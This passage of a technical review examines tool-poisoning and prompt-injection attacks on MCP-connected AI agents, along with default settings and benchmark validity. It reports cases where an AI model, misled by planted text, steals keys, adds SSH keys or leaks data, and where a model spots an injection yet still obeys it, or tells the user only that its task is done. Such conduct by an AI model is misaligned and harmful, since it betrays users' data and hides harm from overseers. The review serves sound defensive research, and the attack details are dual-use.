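Wang and colleagues also took malicious instructions from InjecAgent, an earlier test that plants them in tool results, and put them into tool descriptions. These instructions almost never worked. Qwen3-8B followed them in 0.1% of cases with reasoning on and in none with reasoning off, compared with 41.8% and 14.0% for the cases written for MCPTox.

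One of the researchers' two explanations is timing. InjecAgent's texts specify an action but not when to perform it. Placing the text in a tool result implies that the action should happen immediately, since the model is about to decide on its next step. A tool description stays in the context throughout the conversation, so a bare command there isn't tied to any particular moment. The poisoned descriptions in MCPTox specify an action, a condition for performing it, such as "before any file operation", and a plausible reason to do so.

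The other explanation is that a tool result is more prominent than a description. The result is usually the newest text in the context, while the description is one of many that the model received at the start. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because it didn't retest InjecAgent's texts with a condition added. It also used only one model.

When researchers at Invariant Labs moved their WhatsApp instructions from a tool description into an incoming message, the attack did not work until they made the text look like the end of a message record. They suggest that models may give tool results less authority than descriptions, perhaps because of training on the instruction hierarchy, and that results are less prominent in the context. Wang and colleagues instead assume that results are more prominent.

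Their findings are still compatible if a planted text has to suit the place where the model reads it. Li and Gao's tests of false error messages support this. They made a tool fail and return a message that a required argument was missing, which led the model to fetch private data and call the tool again. Across ten combinations of host and model and three kinds of target, these messages succeeded in 88% of runs on average, compared with 75% for poisoned descriptions. A model would normally supply a missing argument after such an error, so the malicious step looks routine. However, they did only five runs for each combination and target.

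### Are more capable models more susceptible?

Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often easier to attack, because they are better at following instructions. Their best evidence comes from the four sizes of Qwen3, whose reasoning they could turn on and off:

| Qwen3 model | Success with reasoning off | Success with reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 14.0% | 41.8% |
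| 14 billion | 5.1% | 27.1% |
| 32 billion | 23.7% | 58.5% |
| 235 billion | 17.2% | 50.6% |

Reasoning raised the success rate at every model size, by 22 to 35 percentage points. Size had no consistent effect. The 14-billion-parameter model was the most resistant, and the largest model was more resistant than the 32-billion-parameter one. These figures support a claim about reasoning in one family of models, but not a general rule that bigger models are less resistant.

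Other tests of models from that period also suggest that more capable models are more vulnerable. In *When the Manual Lies* (2026), the five most capable models carried out the malicious instructions in more than 89% of cases, while attacks failed on some weaker models because those models could not complete several steps. Song and colleagues likewise attribute the low success rate on Llama 3.1 70B mainly to its limited skill with tools. *MCP-ITP* (2026) shows that limited skill offers little protection. GPT-3.5 Turbo followed poisoned descriptions in 14.9% of MCPTox's cases, but an automated search for more effective wording achieved a success rate of about 84% on the same model.

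Newer models don't follow this pattern. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, July 2026) tested 45 attack scenarios on 18 models through 12 frameworks, which are software kits for building agents. Most of the scenarios hid the instructions in a tool's description. Unlike MCPTox, this test ran the calls, and the researchers' server logged any request that reached it. The attacks succeeded 22.9% of the time overall, ranging from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon's Nova Pro, a much less capable model.

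Anthropic's newer models were far more resistant than its older ones. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 stayed below 2%, while the rates for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 12.5% and 14.5%. Mistral's rate rose from 21.6% for Mistral Large 2 to 43.7% for Mistral Large 3. Shaikh and Montaruli conclude that how much a company invests in alignment predicts resistance better than a model's size or age, though they did not measure that investment.

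The way attacks fail has also changed. Opus 4.8 gave 223 explicit refusals citing the poisoned description in 530 trials, whereas every model in MCPTox refused less than 3% of the time. However, in four of the ten successful attacks on Sonnet 5, the model identified the text as a prompt injection and still made the malicious call. Li and Gao observed similar behavior in Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025.

Some of the low rates may be misleading. The scenarios come from published attacks, which newer models may have been trained on. Shaikh and Montaruli also did not check whether the models could complete the tasks without poisoning, so a model that seldom used its tools would look resistant. That might explain the result for DeepSeek-R1, which complied in only 3.6% of their trials, compared with 70.9% in MCPTox.

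Capable models also differ widely from one another. *COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with the same agent software and included an attack in which a tool description alters the user's arguments. Claude Opus 4.7 never complied, but GPT-5.5 did in 66.7% of trials, Grok 4.3 in 93.3% and Gemini 3.1 in all of them. Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters complied in 33.3%. Each model had only 15 trials, so small differences between them mean little. In two smaller experiments in the same paper, GPT-5.5 complied in one trial out of five.

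*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compares two generations of models in a related system that lets web pages offer tools to agents. One attack on the wording of descriptions succeeded in 45% of trials with GPT-4o and 18% with GPT-5.4, and in 25% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and none with Claude Opus 4.6. But the success rate of another attack rose from 30% to 50% between the two Claude models, and that of a third rose from 72% to 78% between the two GPT models.

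The claim therefore described many models of 2024 and 2025, but it does not hold for every model. A model can obey a hidden instruction only if it understands the instruction and is able to carry it out, so a more capable model loses the accidental protection of being unable to follow it. Whether the model then obeys seems to depend largely on its training, and the results for Anthropic's models show that a highly capable model can resist nearly all known attacks.

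### Installing the attacker's server

Tool poisoning works only if the host connects to a server that the attacker controls. Microsoft made this point when Shaikh and Montaruli reported the problem in AutoGen, its framework for building agents, and added that AutoGen's documentation describes MCP servers as trusted. The researchers made five such reports to four organisations, which rejected them all. The maintainers of the MCP software kit pointed to the host's review of tool calls, and LangChain, another framework, replied that its library was supposed to pass descriptions on unchanged.

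Microsoft's argument is strong when the malicious server runs unrestricted on the user's own computer, because the server's code could read the SSH key and the attacker wouldn't need to persuade a model. A poisoned description is more useful when the server runs elsewhere or in a sandbox, which limits what its code can reach. The attacker can then use the agent's access to files and to other servers, such as the one for the user's WhatsApp account. Hidden instructions are also ordinary text, so a scanner that looks for malicious code may miss them.

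The sites that list such servers do little to help users avoid them. Song and colleagues submitted a test server to Smithery, MCP.so and Glama. All three accepted it without a warning, and Glama labelled it "safe to use". The server's weather tool called a function with a deliberately misspelled name, where a real attacker could have put harmful code. The researchers stated in the server's documentation that it simulated malicious behaviour.

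This is weaker evidence about tool poisoning than it may seem, because the tool's description was harmless and so the experiment did not test whether the sites would detect hidden instructions. The misspelled function was also harmless, so Glama's label is arguably correct. But a reviewer who had read the documentation would at least have asked questions, and apparently nobody did.

Song and colleagues also built an imitation of such a site, with four malicious servers among 13, and asked 20 people to choose servers for a travel-planning agent. Fifteen of them (75%) picked at least one malicious server. This is close to chance, because participants chose about three servers each, and three random picks would include a malicious one about 71% of the time. Nothing on the site seems to have deterred them from choosing malicious servers. After the researchers told participants that four servers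 were malicious, only one found them all, and eight found none.

An attacker can take over an existing server and serve poisoned descriptions under a listing that users already trust. Li and Gao collected 67,057 servers from six registries in June and July 2025 and looked for ways to do this. Most listings on the four registries that only index servers link to code on GitHub, where a username becomes available again 90 days after its owner deletes the account. Li and Gao found 212 listings whose owners' old usernames anyone could register. For another 304, the owner had changed username and GitHub was redirecting visitors from the old address. An attacker could end the redirect by claiming the old name and recreating the project there.

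Among 5,659 configuration examples on MCP.so, Li and Gao found nine GitHub access tokens that server owners had exposed, of which five still worked in July 2025. An attacker with one of the working tokens could have changed the server's code and descriptions directly. When they repeated the search later, Li and Gao found only one token, which had expired.

An attacker could also give a malicious package a name similar to that of a legitimate one. On npm, a registry for JavaScript software, Li and Gao found 408 groups of MCP packages whose names differed only in additions such as "mcp" or "server". In 80.6% of these groups, the packages came from different maintainers. Most may be legitimate, but an impostor would not stand out among them.

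### What 18 suspicious descriptions indicate

Li and Gao also built a scanner, MCPInspect, and ran it on servers from the four index registries. It flagged 18 servers for suspicious tool descriptions and 833 as vulnerable because of programming errors. Typically, a vulnerable server takes an argument from the model and runs it as code without checking it, and a poisoned description from another server can influence that argument. The researchers manually checked 41 of the 833 servers and found a real flaw in 37.

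Most of the 18 suspicious descriptions belonged to demonstrations, such as a deliberately insecure server for teaching security. Five came from developers who apparently meant no harm. One of these five included an instruction to list the messages in an inbox and then use a second tool to remove an email. This is an ordinary workflow, but it could go wrong if another server has a tool with the same name. Li and Gao do not identify any of the 18 as a live attack.

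The 18 servers are mainly demonstrations and honest mistakes, so dividing 18 by 67,057, which gives about one server in 3,700, would not measure the rate of attacks even if the denominator were corrected. The denominator needs correcting because the scanner did not cover all of the servers and several listings could lead to the same project. Li and Gao base their own rates on 31,058 successful extractions of tools.

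The low number is not reassuring either, because the scanner searched only for variations on "ignore previous instruction" and for labels that mark text as important. MCPTox's basic cases used neither, and adding such phrases raised their success rate by less than three points, so an attacker loses little by leaving them out. An English word list would also miss a description in Chinese or German that presents data theft as a compliance step. This was one of the most effective approaches in Shaikh and Montaruli's test, succeeding in 66% of trials.

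A single scan also misses any server whose developer adds the hidden instructions later. The number of poisoned servers also doesn't indicate how many people they reach. A few popular servers account for most installations, so a poisoned update to one of them could affect more users than hundreds of malicious servers that nobody installs. Li and Gao's survey shows that crude, openly worded poisoning was rare in public listings in mid-2025, but it doesn't show how common carefully written attacks are.

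## What default settings let a misled model do

A misled model does harm only if the host runs its tool call and the server can reach something worth stealing or changing. Both conditions depend on settings that someone chose before the attack. Those settings can determine whether a planted sentence that misleads the model exposes a company's keys or only produces an error message.

### The configuration in the 2025 audit

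Radosevich and Halloran published the configuration file they used for the attacks on Claude in their audit. The host connects the servers listed in this file. Each entry gives the command that starts a server and any arguments and environment variables for it.

The Filesystem server's only setting was the folder it could use, and the researchers set it to the user's entire home directory. That directory holds the user's documents and the hidden files used in two of the audit's attacks. One of these files runs at the start of each terminal session, and the other lists accepted SSH keys. If the setting had named a single project folder, the server would have rejected calls to change those files, even if an attacker had completely misled the model.

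The Everything server held the OpenAI and Hugging Face keys that Claude later sent over Slack, along with a pair of access keys for Amazon's cloud service. None of its seven tools connects to those companies, so the server didn't need the keys, but `printEnv` could print them. The Slack server received its own token, which it needs, and Chroma kept its database in a folder inside the home directory.

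Removing `printEnv` alone would not have protected the keys. On a Mac, which the researchers used, Claude Desktop keeps its configuration file in the home directory too, with the keys in plain text. The Filesystem server could therefore read all of them, including the Slack token. It could also edit the file to add a server that the host would start at its next launch.

Much of this danger could be detected before any attack. Radosevich and Halloran also built McpSafetyScanner, which uses GPT-4o agents to look for ways to misuse a configuration. In less than a minute, it warned that an attacker could change startup files, add SSH keys, print environment variables and post to Slack without authorisation. The researchers already knew about these weaknesses, however, so the test doesn't show how well the scanner would do on an unfamiliar configuration.

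### How much of this was a default

Installing Claude Desktop was apparently not enough to expose a user, although the audit describes Filesystem, Slack and Everything as packaged with it. The researchers' own configuration file starts each of the three servers with a command that fetches it from a public package registry, so someone had to write those entries. The Model Context Protocol project's official instructions, in a copy from April 2026, also tell users to add each server to the host's configuration. Their Filesystem example contains a placeholder path that the user has to replace with a real folder.

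The same instructions pass a GitHub token to the GitHub server as an environment variable. The audit also passed keys this way, but to a test server that didn't need them. The researchers therefore chose the home directory, the keys and the combination of servers.

The servers came with `printEnv` available and with Filesystem able to write as well as read, so the audit's configuration file did not need to enable either. The host also did not isolate the server that returned the planted text from the one that could post to Slack. The audit shows what default servers allow after a careless setup, which is a narrower finding than a flaw in every new installation of Claude Desktop.

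Parts of that setup are plausible. Sharing the whole home directory takes one line and saves the user from adding folders later. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* advises hosts to warn users about commands that access the home directory or SSH keys, and to start local servers with restricted access. Keys in the Everything server are less likely because few people outside software development would run a test server, though those who do often have such keys. The audit did not survey real configurations, so it can't show how common either mistake is.

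### Three abilities that add up to theft

The Slack attack needed three abilities, each from a different server. Chroma brought in the attacker's text, the Everything server supplied the keys, and Slack sent them to someone else. Willison named this combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (June 2025). It consists of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to send that data to an outside party. Each is an ordinary reason to install a tool, and a user who adds them one at a time may not notice when the setup becomes dangerous.

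Willison argues that MCP encourages this by inviting people to mix tools from different sources. A company that builds a whole product can find and close the routes data might leave by, but it can't control which servers a user adds. MCP also isolates servers from one another, which makes the problem harder to notice because a server's developer can't tell what else the host has connected.

Some tools provide more than one of the three abilities. An email tool can reach private messages and brings in text from anyone who knows the address. Any tool that requests a web page can send data out, because the URL can contain the data. Willison gives GitHub's official server as an example of a single server with all three abilities. It could read issues that strangers had filed on public projects, open the user's private repositories, and create pull requests that exposed what it found there.

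The table applies this reasoning to several combinations. It assumes that the host runs every call and that the model follows the planted text.

| Servers | Outsiders' text | Private data | Outward route or power to change | What a misled model could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chroma and Everything, with keys | Stored documents | Keys | None | Display the keys in the conversation |
| Chroma, Everything with keys, and Slack | Stored documents and Slack messages | Keys | Slack messages | Send the keys to another member of the workspace |
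| Chroma and Filesystem, with the home directory | Stored documents | Personal files | Changes to files | Give an attacker remote access |
| Fetch and Filesystem, with one project folder | Web pages | The project's files | Web requests | Send the project's files to an attacker's website |
| GitHub | Public problem reports | Private repositories | Pull requests | Publish private code |

Fetch, which retrieves web pages, and Filesystem are both current reference servers. Together they complete the trifecta. Sharing only one folder doesn't prevent this, but it limits what an attacker can steal.

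Combining Chroma and Filesystem shows a limit of Willison's rule. Neither server is built to send data to an outsider, but once Claude had used the pair to add the attacker's SSH key, the attacker could copy files without further help from the model. Disconnecting Slack would have stopped the first attack but not this one. The trifecta describes how data gets stolen through an agent, but when an agent has a tool that can change files or run code, exposure to untrusted text may be enough for an attack.

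### Estimates of the risk from adding servers

Golan Yosef of Pynt, which sells security products for software interfaces, tried to measure how often such combinations occur. According to *MCP Poses Security Risks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Yosef examined more than 280 popular servers to see whether each one processed input from sources that nobody can fully verify, such as emails or web pages, and whether it allowed powerful actions, such as running code or accessing files.

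Of these servers, 72% exposed at least one sensitive ability, 13% accepted unsafe input, and 9% did both. Yosef estimated that a setup with two servers has a 36% chance of being exploitable, rising to 52% with three, 71% with five and 92% with ten. Yosef did not publish the formula, so nobody can check those estimates directly.

The published shares do allow a rough comparison. Suppose that a user picks n servers independently and at random, and that the setup is exploitable if at least one accepts unsafe input and at least one, possibly the same one, allows a sensitive action. A server has neither property with probability 1 − (0.72 + 0.13 − 0.09), or 0.24. The chance of an exploitable setup is then

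P(n) = 1 − 0.87ⁿ − 0.28ⁿ + 0.24ⁿ

The second term removes setups in which no server accepts unsafe input, and the third removes those in which none allows a sensitive action. The last term adds back setups with neither kind of server, because the formula has subtracted them twice. The result is 9% for one server, as it should be, and 22%, 33%, 50% and 75% for two, three, five and ten servers.

The risk therefore grows quickly with each added server, but Pynt's figures are well above what its own shares imply if servers are chosen at random. Yosef may have given more weight to servers that people often install together, or may have used a broader definition of an exploitable setup. Pynt also benefits if customers find the numbers alarming. Both sets of figures give the chance that the necessary tools are present. The chance that an attack succeeds is lower, because the model may ignore the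 planted text.

Yosef also attacked real setups. In one, a web scraper fetched a page the attacker had written, a second component interpreted part of it as commands, and a third ran them. The attack depended on all three components, which supports examining servers together even if the percentages are unreliable.

### A leak through a private Slack channel

Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* (2025) describes how data could leave through Anthropic's original Slack server even if a user, as a safeguard, let the agent post only to one private channel. In the audit's demonstration, by contrast, the keys stayed inside the user's own workspace.

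When someone posts a link, Slack visits the address to prepare a preview, and Anthropic's server left this feature on. In a demonstration with Claude Desktop, the user asked for a summary of a document to share with colleagues. Text planted in the document led Claude to read the latest message in one channel, add it to the end of a web address and post the resulting link in a private channel. Slack then requested the address, and the message appeared in the attacker's web server logs. The attacker did not need an account in the workspace, and nobody had to click the link.

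In a second demonstration, the developer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to analyse a source file that contained instructions in invisible characters. The agent posted a link containing an API key from the project's settings. The audit's attack used the same Slack server, so a differently worded file could probably have sent those keys outside the company too.

Here the permission was narrow and the server enforced it correctly, but the user had misjudged what posting a message could do. Willison's blog collection *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* reports a close parallel from May 2026. Microsoft's agent Copilot Cowork could email the user's own inbox without approval. Those emails could contain images from outside websites, and opening an email made the user's software request the images from addresses that could carry private data.

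Embrace The Red reported the Slack problem to Anthropic on 27 May 2025. Anthropic archived the server two days later, but it is unclear whether the report prompted this. The server was still getting more than 14,000 downloads a week when the advisory appeared. Anthropic did not plan a fix, although adding two settings to the server's code would have turned the previews off. As far as Embrace The Red could tell, Anthropic also did not plan an entry in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue, which many companies use to find software they need to update. Zencoder's takeover of the server does not protect people who still run the old package.

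### The dispute over the official software kits

In April 2026, the security company OX Security drew attention to a different default, which concerns how the official software kits start local servers. A host usually runs a local server as a separate program and exchanges text with it over standard input and output (stdio). To start the server, the kits run the command in the configuration. If that command does something other than start an MCP server, the kit returns an error, but only after the command has run.

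This becomes dangerous when the application lets strangers, and not just its developer, write the command. *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reports that OX Security ran commands on six live platforms and made more than 30 disclosures to software projects. A technical account from OX Security describes how this happened at Letta AI, whose website offered only remote connections although its server also accepted stdio ones. LangFlow, a research tool owned by IBM, let visitors change the configuration without logging in, and the researchers found 915 copies of it open to the internet.

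OX Security estimates that up to 200,000 installations are vulnerable and cites more than 150 million downloads of the affected software. Neither figure is a count of successful attacks. An application that runs only commands its developer fixed in advance is not vulnerable to this attack, even if it uses the same kit.

Anthropic declined to change the design, replying that it "does represent a secure default", according to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*. The developers of LangChain and of FastMCP, another software kit, also denied that theirs had a flaw. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* explains that the kit does not try to protect the host from a local server because the server can already run any code once the user starts it. The policy also says that stdio "is not a sandbox".

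This defence is right about the basic mechanism, because software that launches programs has to run the command it receives, but it is less convincing about the default. When many independent projects make the same mistake, a warning in the kit would probably prevent some of these mistakes. OX Security proposed letting users choose only from commands the developer had prepared, or requiring developers to set an option with "unsafe" in its name.

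A list that names only the permitted programs would achieve less. Flowise, another platform, had such a list, and the researchers got around it by using a permitted program to start a different command. The official instructions use that program to launch several reference servers, so banning it would break ordinary setups. A safe list would have to specify the entire command, including its arguments.

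The Model Context Protocol's guidance makes hosts responsible for most of this work. If a host offers one-click installation of local servers, it must first show the user the exact command and get their consent. In *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, Kale (2026) argues that the July 2026 revision moved more enforcement from the protocol to developers and their systems. Because withdrawing features requires 12 months' notice, the new arrangement will remain in place until at least mid-2027.

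None of this requires anyone to mislead a model. At Letta AI, the researchers' text went from a web request to the operating system, and the result would have been the same if the platform had no model. Training a model to refuse harmful requests would not help, because the problem is a software flaw, or a hazardous default that leads to software flaws.

The code editor Windsurf is the exception, because the attack there began with coercion. The user copied a prompt from an attacker's website, and the site served hidden instructions to Windsurf when the editor visited it. Windsurf's agent then added an entry to its own MCP configuration without showing the user the change, and the new command ran immediately. OX Security calls this a zero-click attack, though the user had to visit the site and copy the prompt. In Cursor, according to the company's reply, the user has to accept an edit to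 the MCP configuration file first.

### Standing approval

Many hosts let users approve a tool once and skip the prompt from then on. This standing approval usually covers the tool's name or a type of command, whatever the arguments. A user who allows `slack_post_message` after seeing a few meeting summaries has also allowed a message that contains a password. Approval given when the conversation looks safe still applies after the agent has read a stranger's document. In the audit's Slack attack, a user with standing approval for the tools involved would have learned about the message only after it was sent.

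People let tools run without approval because constant prompts are tiring. Claude Code originally required approval for every file write and shell command, and some developers responded by switching the checks off altogether, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Embrace The Red calls the gradual move to unsupervised tools a "normalization of deviance", in which each uneventful run makes the next shortcut seem reasonable.

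Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users had at some point either bypassed them or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. Nearly half of users of the command-line version had written a rule to allow certain commands automatically. Many of these rules covered the program that runs Python or JavaScript code, so in practice they permitted almost anything.

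Most of the commands were probably safe, so a 97% approval rate does not prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

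The testers worked in a practice environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing the prompts with its own product. Even so, the difference in care would have to be very large to turn 13.6% into dependable protection. Willison, who is sceptical of some of Anthropic's other security claims, agrees that people cannot safely approve an agent's actions every few steps.

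On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making an automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Calls that look safe now run without the user's approval, and the user usually hears about a call only if the check blocks it. The default settings no longer require a person to review each call, so users no longer have to grant standing approval one tool at a time.

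## How tool-use safety is measured

The automated check in Claude Code is useful only if it stops attacks without blocking ordinary work. To test a model or a defence on both counts, researchers give an agent a set of tasks, plant instructions in some of the material it reads, and record what it does. Even if most of the attacks never reach the agent, the test can run without errors and produce a plausible percentage.

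### What a valid test needs

*Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to open a checklist for new suppliers and confirm that each one is in the company's database. An attacker has hidden a comment in the checklist instructing the agent to look up the suppliers' bank account details and email them to an outside address.

The agent must be able to do the user's task, so the checklist has to exist, the database has to contain the suppliers, and the model has to be able to write a tool call. An agent's failure to email the bank details isn't evidence of security if the agent cannot call tools.

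The planted instruction must also reach the model. If researchers put it in a file the task doesn't require, the agent may never open the file, and the test will record that the agent resisted an attack it never encountered.

The condition for a successful attack has to specify both the tool and its arguments. In the supplier example, the user's task and the attack both need `execute_sql_query`, which runs a database query. If any call to this tool counts as a successful attack, an agent that ignores the comment and does its job will fail the test. A sound condition specifies an action only the attacker wants, such as a `send_email` call with the attacker's address as the recipient.

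Whether a text counts as an attack also depends on what its writer has the authority to change. *MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit that turns ordinary agent benchmarks into security tests, gives the example of a seller. The seller is entitled to change a product's price, so an agent that pays the new price has only used the seller's data. But the seller has no authority over the customer's delivery address, so a product name that persuades the agent to change the address is an attack. The researchers also run each task without planted text and exclude any attack whose success condition the agent meets in that run.

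### InjecAgent and AgentDojo

Most current tests build on two benchmarks from 2024. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 cases. Each case starts as if the agent had already called the right tool and received a result containing the attacker's instruction, so every attack reaches the model. The attack succeeds if the agent then calls the attacker's tool. If the aim is to steal data, GPT-4 makes up the result of that call, and the agent must then also send the data out.

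An agent based on GPT-4 followed the planted instructions in 24% of cases, and in 47% when the researchers added a fixed demand to ignore all previous instructions. GPT-4 had also drafted the attacks, and about 30% of the drafts lacked a detail that the tool required, such as the currency for a sale of bitcoin. The researchers corrected these drafts by hand, because an agent would have had to ask for the missing detail and its question would have counted as resistance.

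InjecAgent skips most of the user's task, whereas *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has agents carry out whole tasks in simulated office, Slack, travel and banking systems. The first version combined 97 user tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 security cases. A program then checks the state of the system, for example to see whether money has moved. The researchers avoided using a language model as the judge because planted text that misleads the agent might mislead the judge too.

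Each AgentDojo task comes with a correct sequence of tool calls, which helps researchers plant text where the agent will look. Hofer and colleagues explain that AgentDojo also gives the agent the attacker's goals as ordinary requests, to check whether the agent can achieve them.

### Three rates and their denominators

If N is the number of attacks and S the number that achieve the attacker's goal, then

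Attack success rate = S / N

For T user tasks, of which the agent completes C,

Task completion rate = C / T

AgentDojo reports the share of tasks an agent completes without attacks and the share it completes under attack. A task under attack counts as completed only if the agent also avoids harmful side effects. A defence that stops the agent at the first suspicious sentence may have a very low attack success rate, but the agent will also complete few tasks under attack.

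For L legitimate requests, of which the model or defence blocks B,

False refusal rate = B / L

An agent can also fail a legitimate task because a file is missing or because it makes a mistake. Those failures lower the completion rate, but they aren't refusals.

The choice of denominator can change the attack success rate considerably. InjecAgent, like MCPTox after it, leaves out responses that it cannot interpret. If an agent gives 50 usable responses to 100 attacks and 20 of the attacks succeed, the rate is 40% of usable responses but 20% of all attacks. A model that often produces garbled output therefore looks safer when the rate is calculated over all attacks.

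Wang and colleagues make a similar distinction for attacks that never reach the agent. If U is the number of attacks whose planted text the agent never reached, they report

Net attack success rate = S / N

Effective attack success rate = S / (N − U)

Their results for Meta-SecAlign, a small Llama model with extra training to resist planted instructions, show how much the net and effective rates can differ. In a simulation of everyday consumer apps, one of 48 attacks succeeded, for a net rate of 2.1%. But the model reached the planted text in only four cases, so the effective rate was 25%. The net rate counts the 44 attacks the model never encountered as failed attacks, while the effective rate is based on only four attacks. The model's score of 22.9% on ordinary tasks suggests that it seldom got far enough for a useful test.

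### The 39 attacks that never arrived

Shaw audited one benchmark, without naming it, and found that 39 of its 43 planted instructions never reached the agent. The software inserted an instruction only if the description of its location matched one of four fixed phrases. Otherwise it gave no warning, and the test ran on the default content of a shared environment but still counted as an attack. The published results therefore came mostly from one planted text, repeated dozens of times, rather than from the varied attacks that the benchmark's paper described.

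The benchmark also recorded a success whenever the agent used a tool on the attacker's list, whatever the arguments. This second fault raised the attack success rate, although the missing attacks might have lowered it.

To measure this effect, Shaw built a corrected version of the test, ran it and scored the same records both ways. Scoring by tool name gave 56 successes in 258 runs (21.7%), while scoring by tool and arguments gave three (1.2%). In the other 53 runs, the agent used a listed tool without doing what the attacker wanted.

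The 258 runs tested the same 43 attacks on six setups, four of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and two of Llama 3.1 8B. All three real successes were against Terra. Scoring by name inflated the success rate about eighteenfold, but that ratio is based on just three successful runs. With a more susceptible model, the two methods would agree on more of the successes and the ratio would be smaller.

The benchmark also miscounted false refusals. Its shared environment lacked files that some legitimate tasks needed, and the software attributed the resulting errors to the defence. The problem should have been noticeable, because the benchmark reported a high false refusal rate even with no defence in place. In Shaw's own runs, counting these failures separately lowered the rate from 10.3% to 6.7%.

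The same fault had given Gemma 4 12B a false refusal rate of 100% in the earlier results, and this was attributed to an inability to use tools. When Shaw gave Gemma ten trivial tasks, it made valid tool calls in all ten. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B made none, so Shaw describes its security as unmeasurable rather than counting the lack of valid calls as safe behavior.

Nobody could have found these errors from the published results, because the software saved only percentages. Shaw's version saves every tool call with its arguments and result. It also won't start if the place for a planted instruction doesn't exist, if the user's task would never lead the agent there, or if the attacker's condition could never be met.

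The largest correction is for Llama 3.1 8B. The original benchmark reported an attack success rate of 62.8%. In Shaw's version the rate was zero, even though the model reached the planted text in 41 of the 43 attacks. The two rates aren't directly comparable because the original came mostly from a single crude text, while Shaw's came from subtler, multi-step attacks. Llama might still follow the crude text. Shaw therefore concludes that a valid test does not reproduce the reported vulnerability, not that the model is safe.

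### Four setups of GPT-5.6 Terra

Shaw used the corrected test to compare three defences on GPT-5.6 Terra, with 43 attacks and 52 legitimate tasks. Each defence reviews or restricts tool calls before they run.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Legitimate tasks counted as falsely refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 43 (2.3%) | 4 of 52 (7.7%) |
| Fixed rules that reject dangerous arguments | 1 of 43 (2.3%) | 3 of 52 (5.8%) |
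| Only the tools that the request seems to need | 0 of 43 | 3 of 52 (5.8%) |
| A second model that judges each call | 1 of 43 (2.3%) | 6 of 52 (11.5%) |

Shaw concludes that the judge blocked more legitimate work without improving security. The increase amounts to two tasks, because the undefended agent had already failed four. Those four cannot be false refusals, since there was no defence, and two of the defences appear to reduce that number. The judge's records are better evidence, because they cover 367 decisions, in which it blocked 6% of legitimate calls and missed the one successful attack.

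The last column has another weakness. Shaw counts a legitimate task as complete if the agent used all the required tools, regardless of their arguments:

Completion rate = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[Rᵢ ⊆ Tᵢ]

Here n is the number of tasks, Rᵢ is the set of tools that task i requires, and Tᵢ is the set that the agent used. The term 1[…] equals 1 if the agent used every required tool and 0 otherwise. The false refusal rate is 1 minus this completion rate. An agent that looked up the wrong supplier and saved a useless report would still pass if it used the required tools. Shaw therefore scores the user's task with the same shortcut that the audit criticises in the scoring of attacks. AgentDojo avoids this problem by checking the system's final state.

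Shaw also checked whether the agent told the user about the attack. After the one successful attack on the undefended model, the agent reported only that it had finished the requested task. A test that relied on the agent's final message would have missed the theft.

The audit has a single author, Shaw, and covers one benchmark, with five tools and 43 fixed attacks. Shaw is withholding the full set of attacks until final publication, so other researchers cannot yet repeat the whole test. Shaw argues that "a nontrivial share of the field's alarming figures" comes from measurement errors. The audit shows that such errors can be large, but one benchmark is not enough to establish how common they are.

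### One try or two hundred

An attacker who fails once can often try again. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The strict refusal rate, which counts requests that a model refuses every time, looks at the same risk from the defender's side.

Even if the chance of success on each try, p, is small, the chance of at least one success is high over many tries. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the example of a 1% chance per try, which becomes a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 tries. They use it to criticise a comparison of two methods for getting chat models to answer harmful requests. The published success rates were 89% and 31%, but the 89% came from taking the best of 392 responses to each request, while the 31% came from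 a single response.

In one experiment, researchers sent ordinary harmful requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, using a setting that made its responses more varied. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best of 17 more elaborate methods had scored 88% in an earlier study with a slightly different judge. Much of the apparent effectiveness of such methods may therefore come from repetition.

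Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 with a system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. In one test, the model operated a computer through its graphical interface while Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan, planted instructions for the model to find. With extended thinking, which lets the model reason at length before it acts, and no added safeguards, the attack success rate was 17.8% after one try and 78.6% after 200.

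If every scenario had the same 17.8% chance on each independent try, the chance of resisting all 200 would be about 1 in 10¹⁷, and the success rate would be almost exactly 100%. The shortfall shows that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. For n scenarios with separate probabilities pᵢ, the expected rate is

P(k) = (1/n) Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ]

All the 200-try rates in this test are multiples of 1/14, which suggests that it had 14 attacker goals, though the system card does not give the number. If so, Shade achieved 11 goals and failed at three. If those three had no chance of success and the others each had about a 23% chance per try, the formula would give both reported figures.

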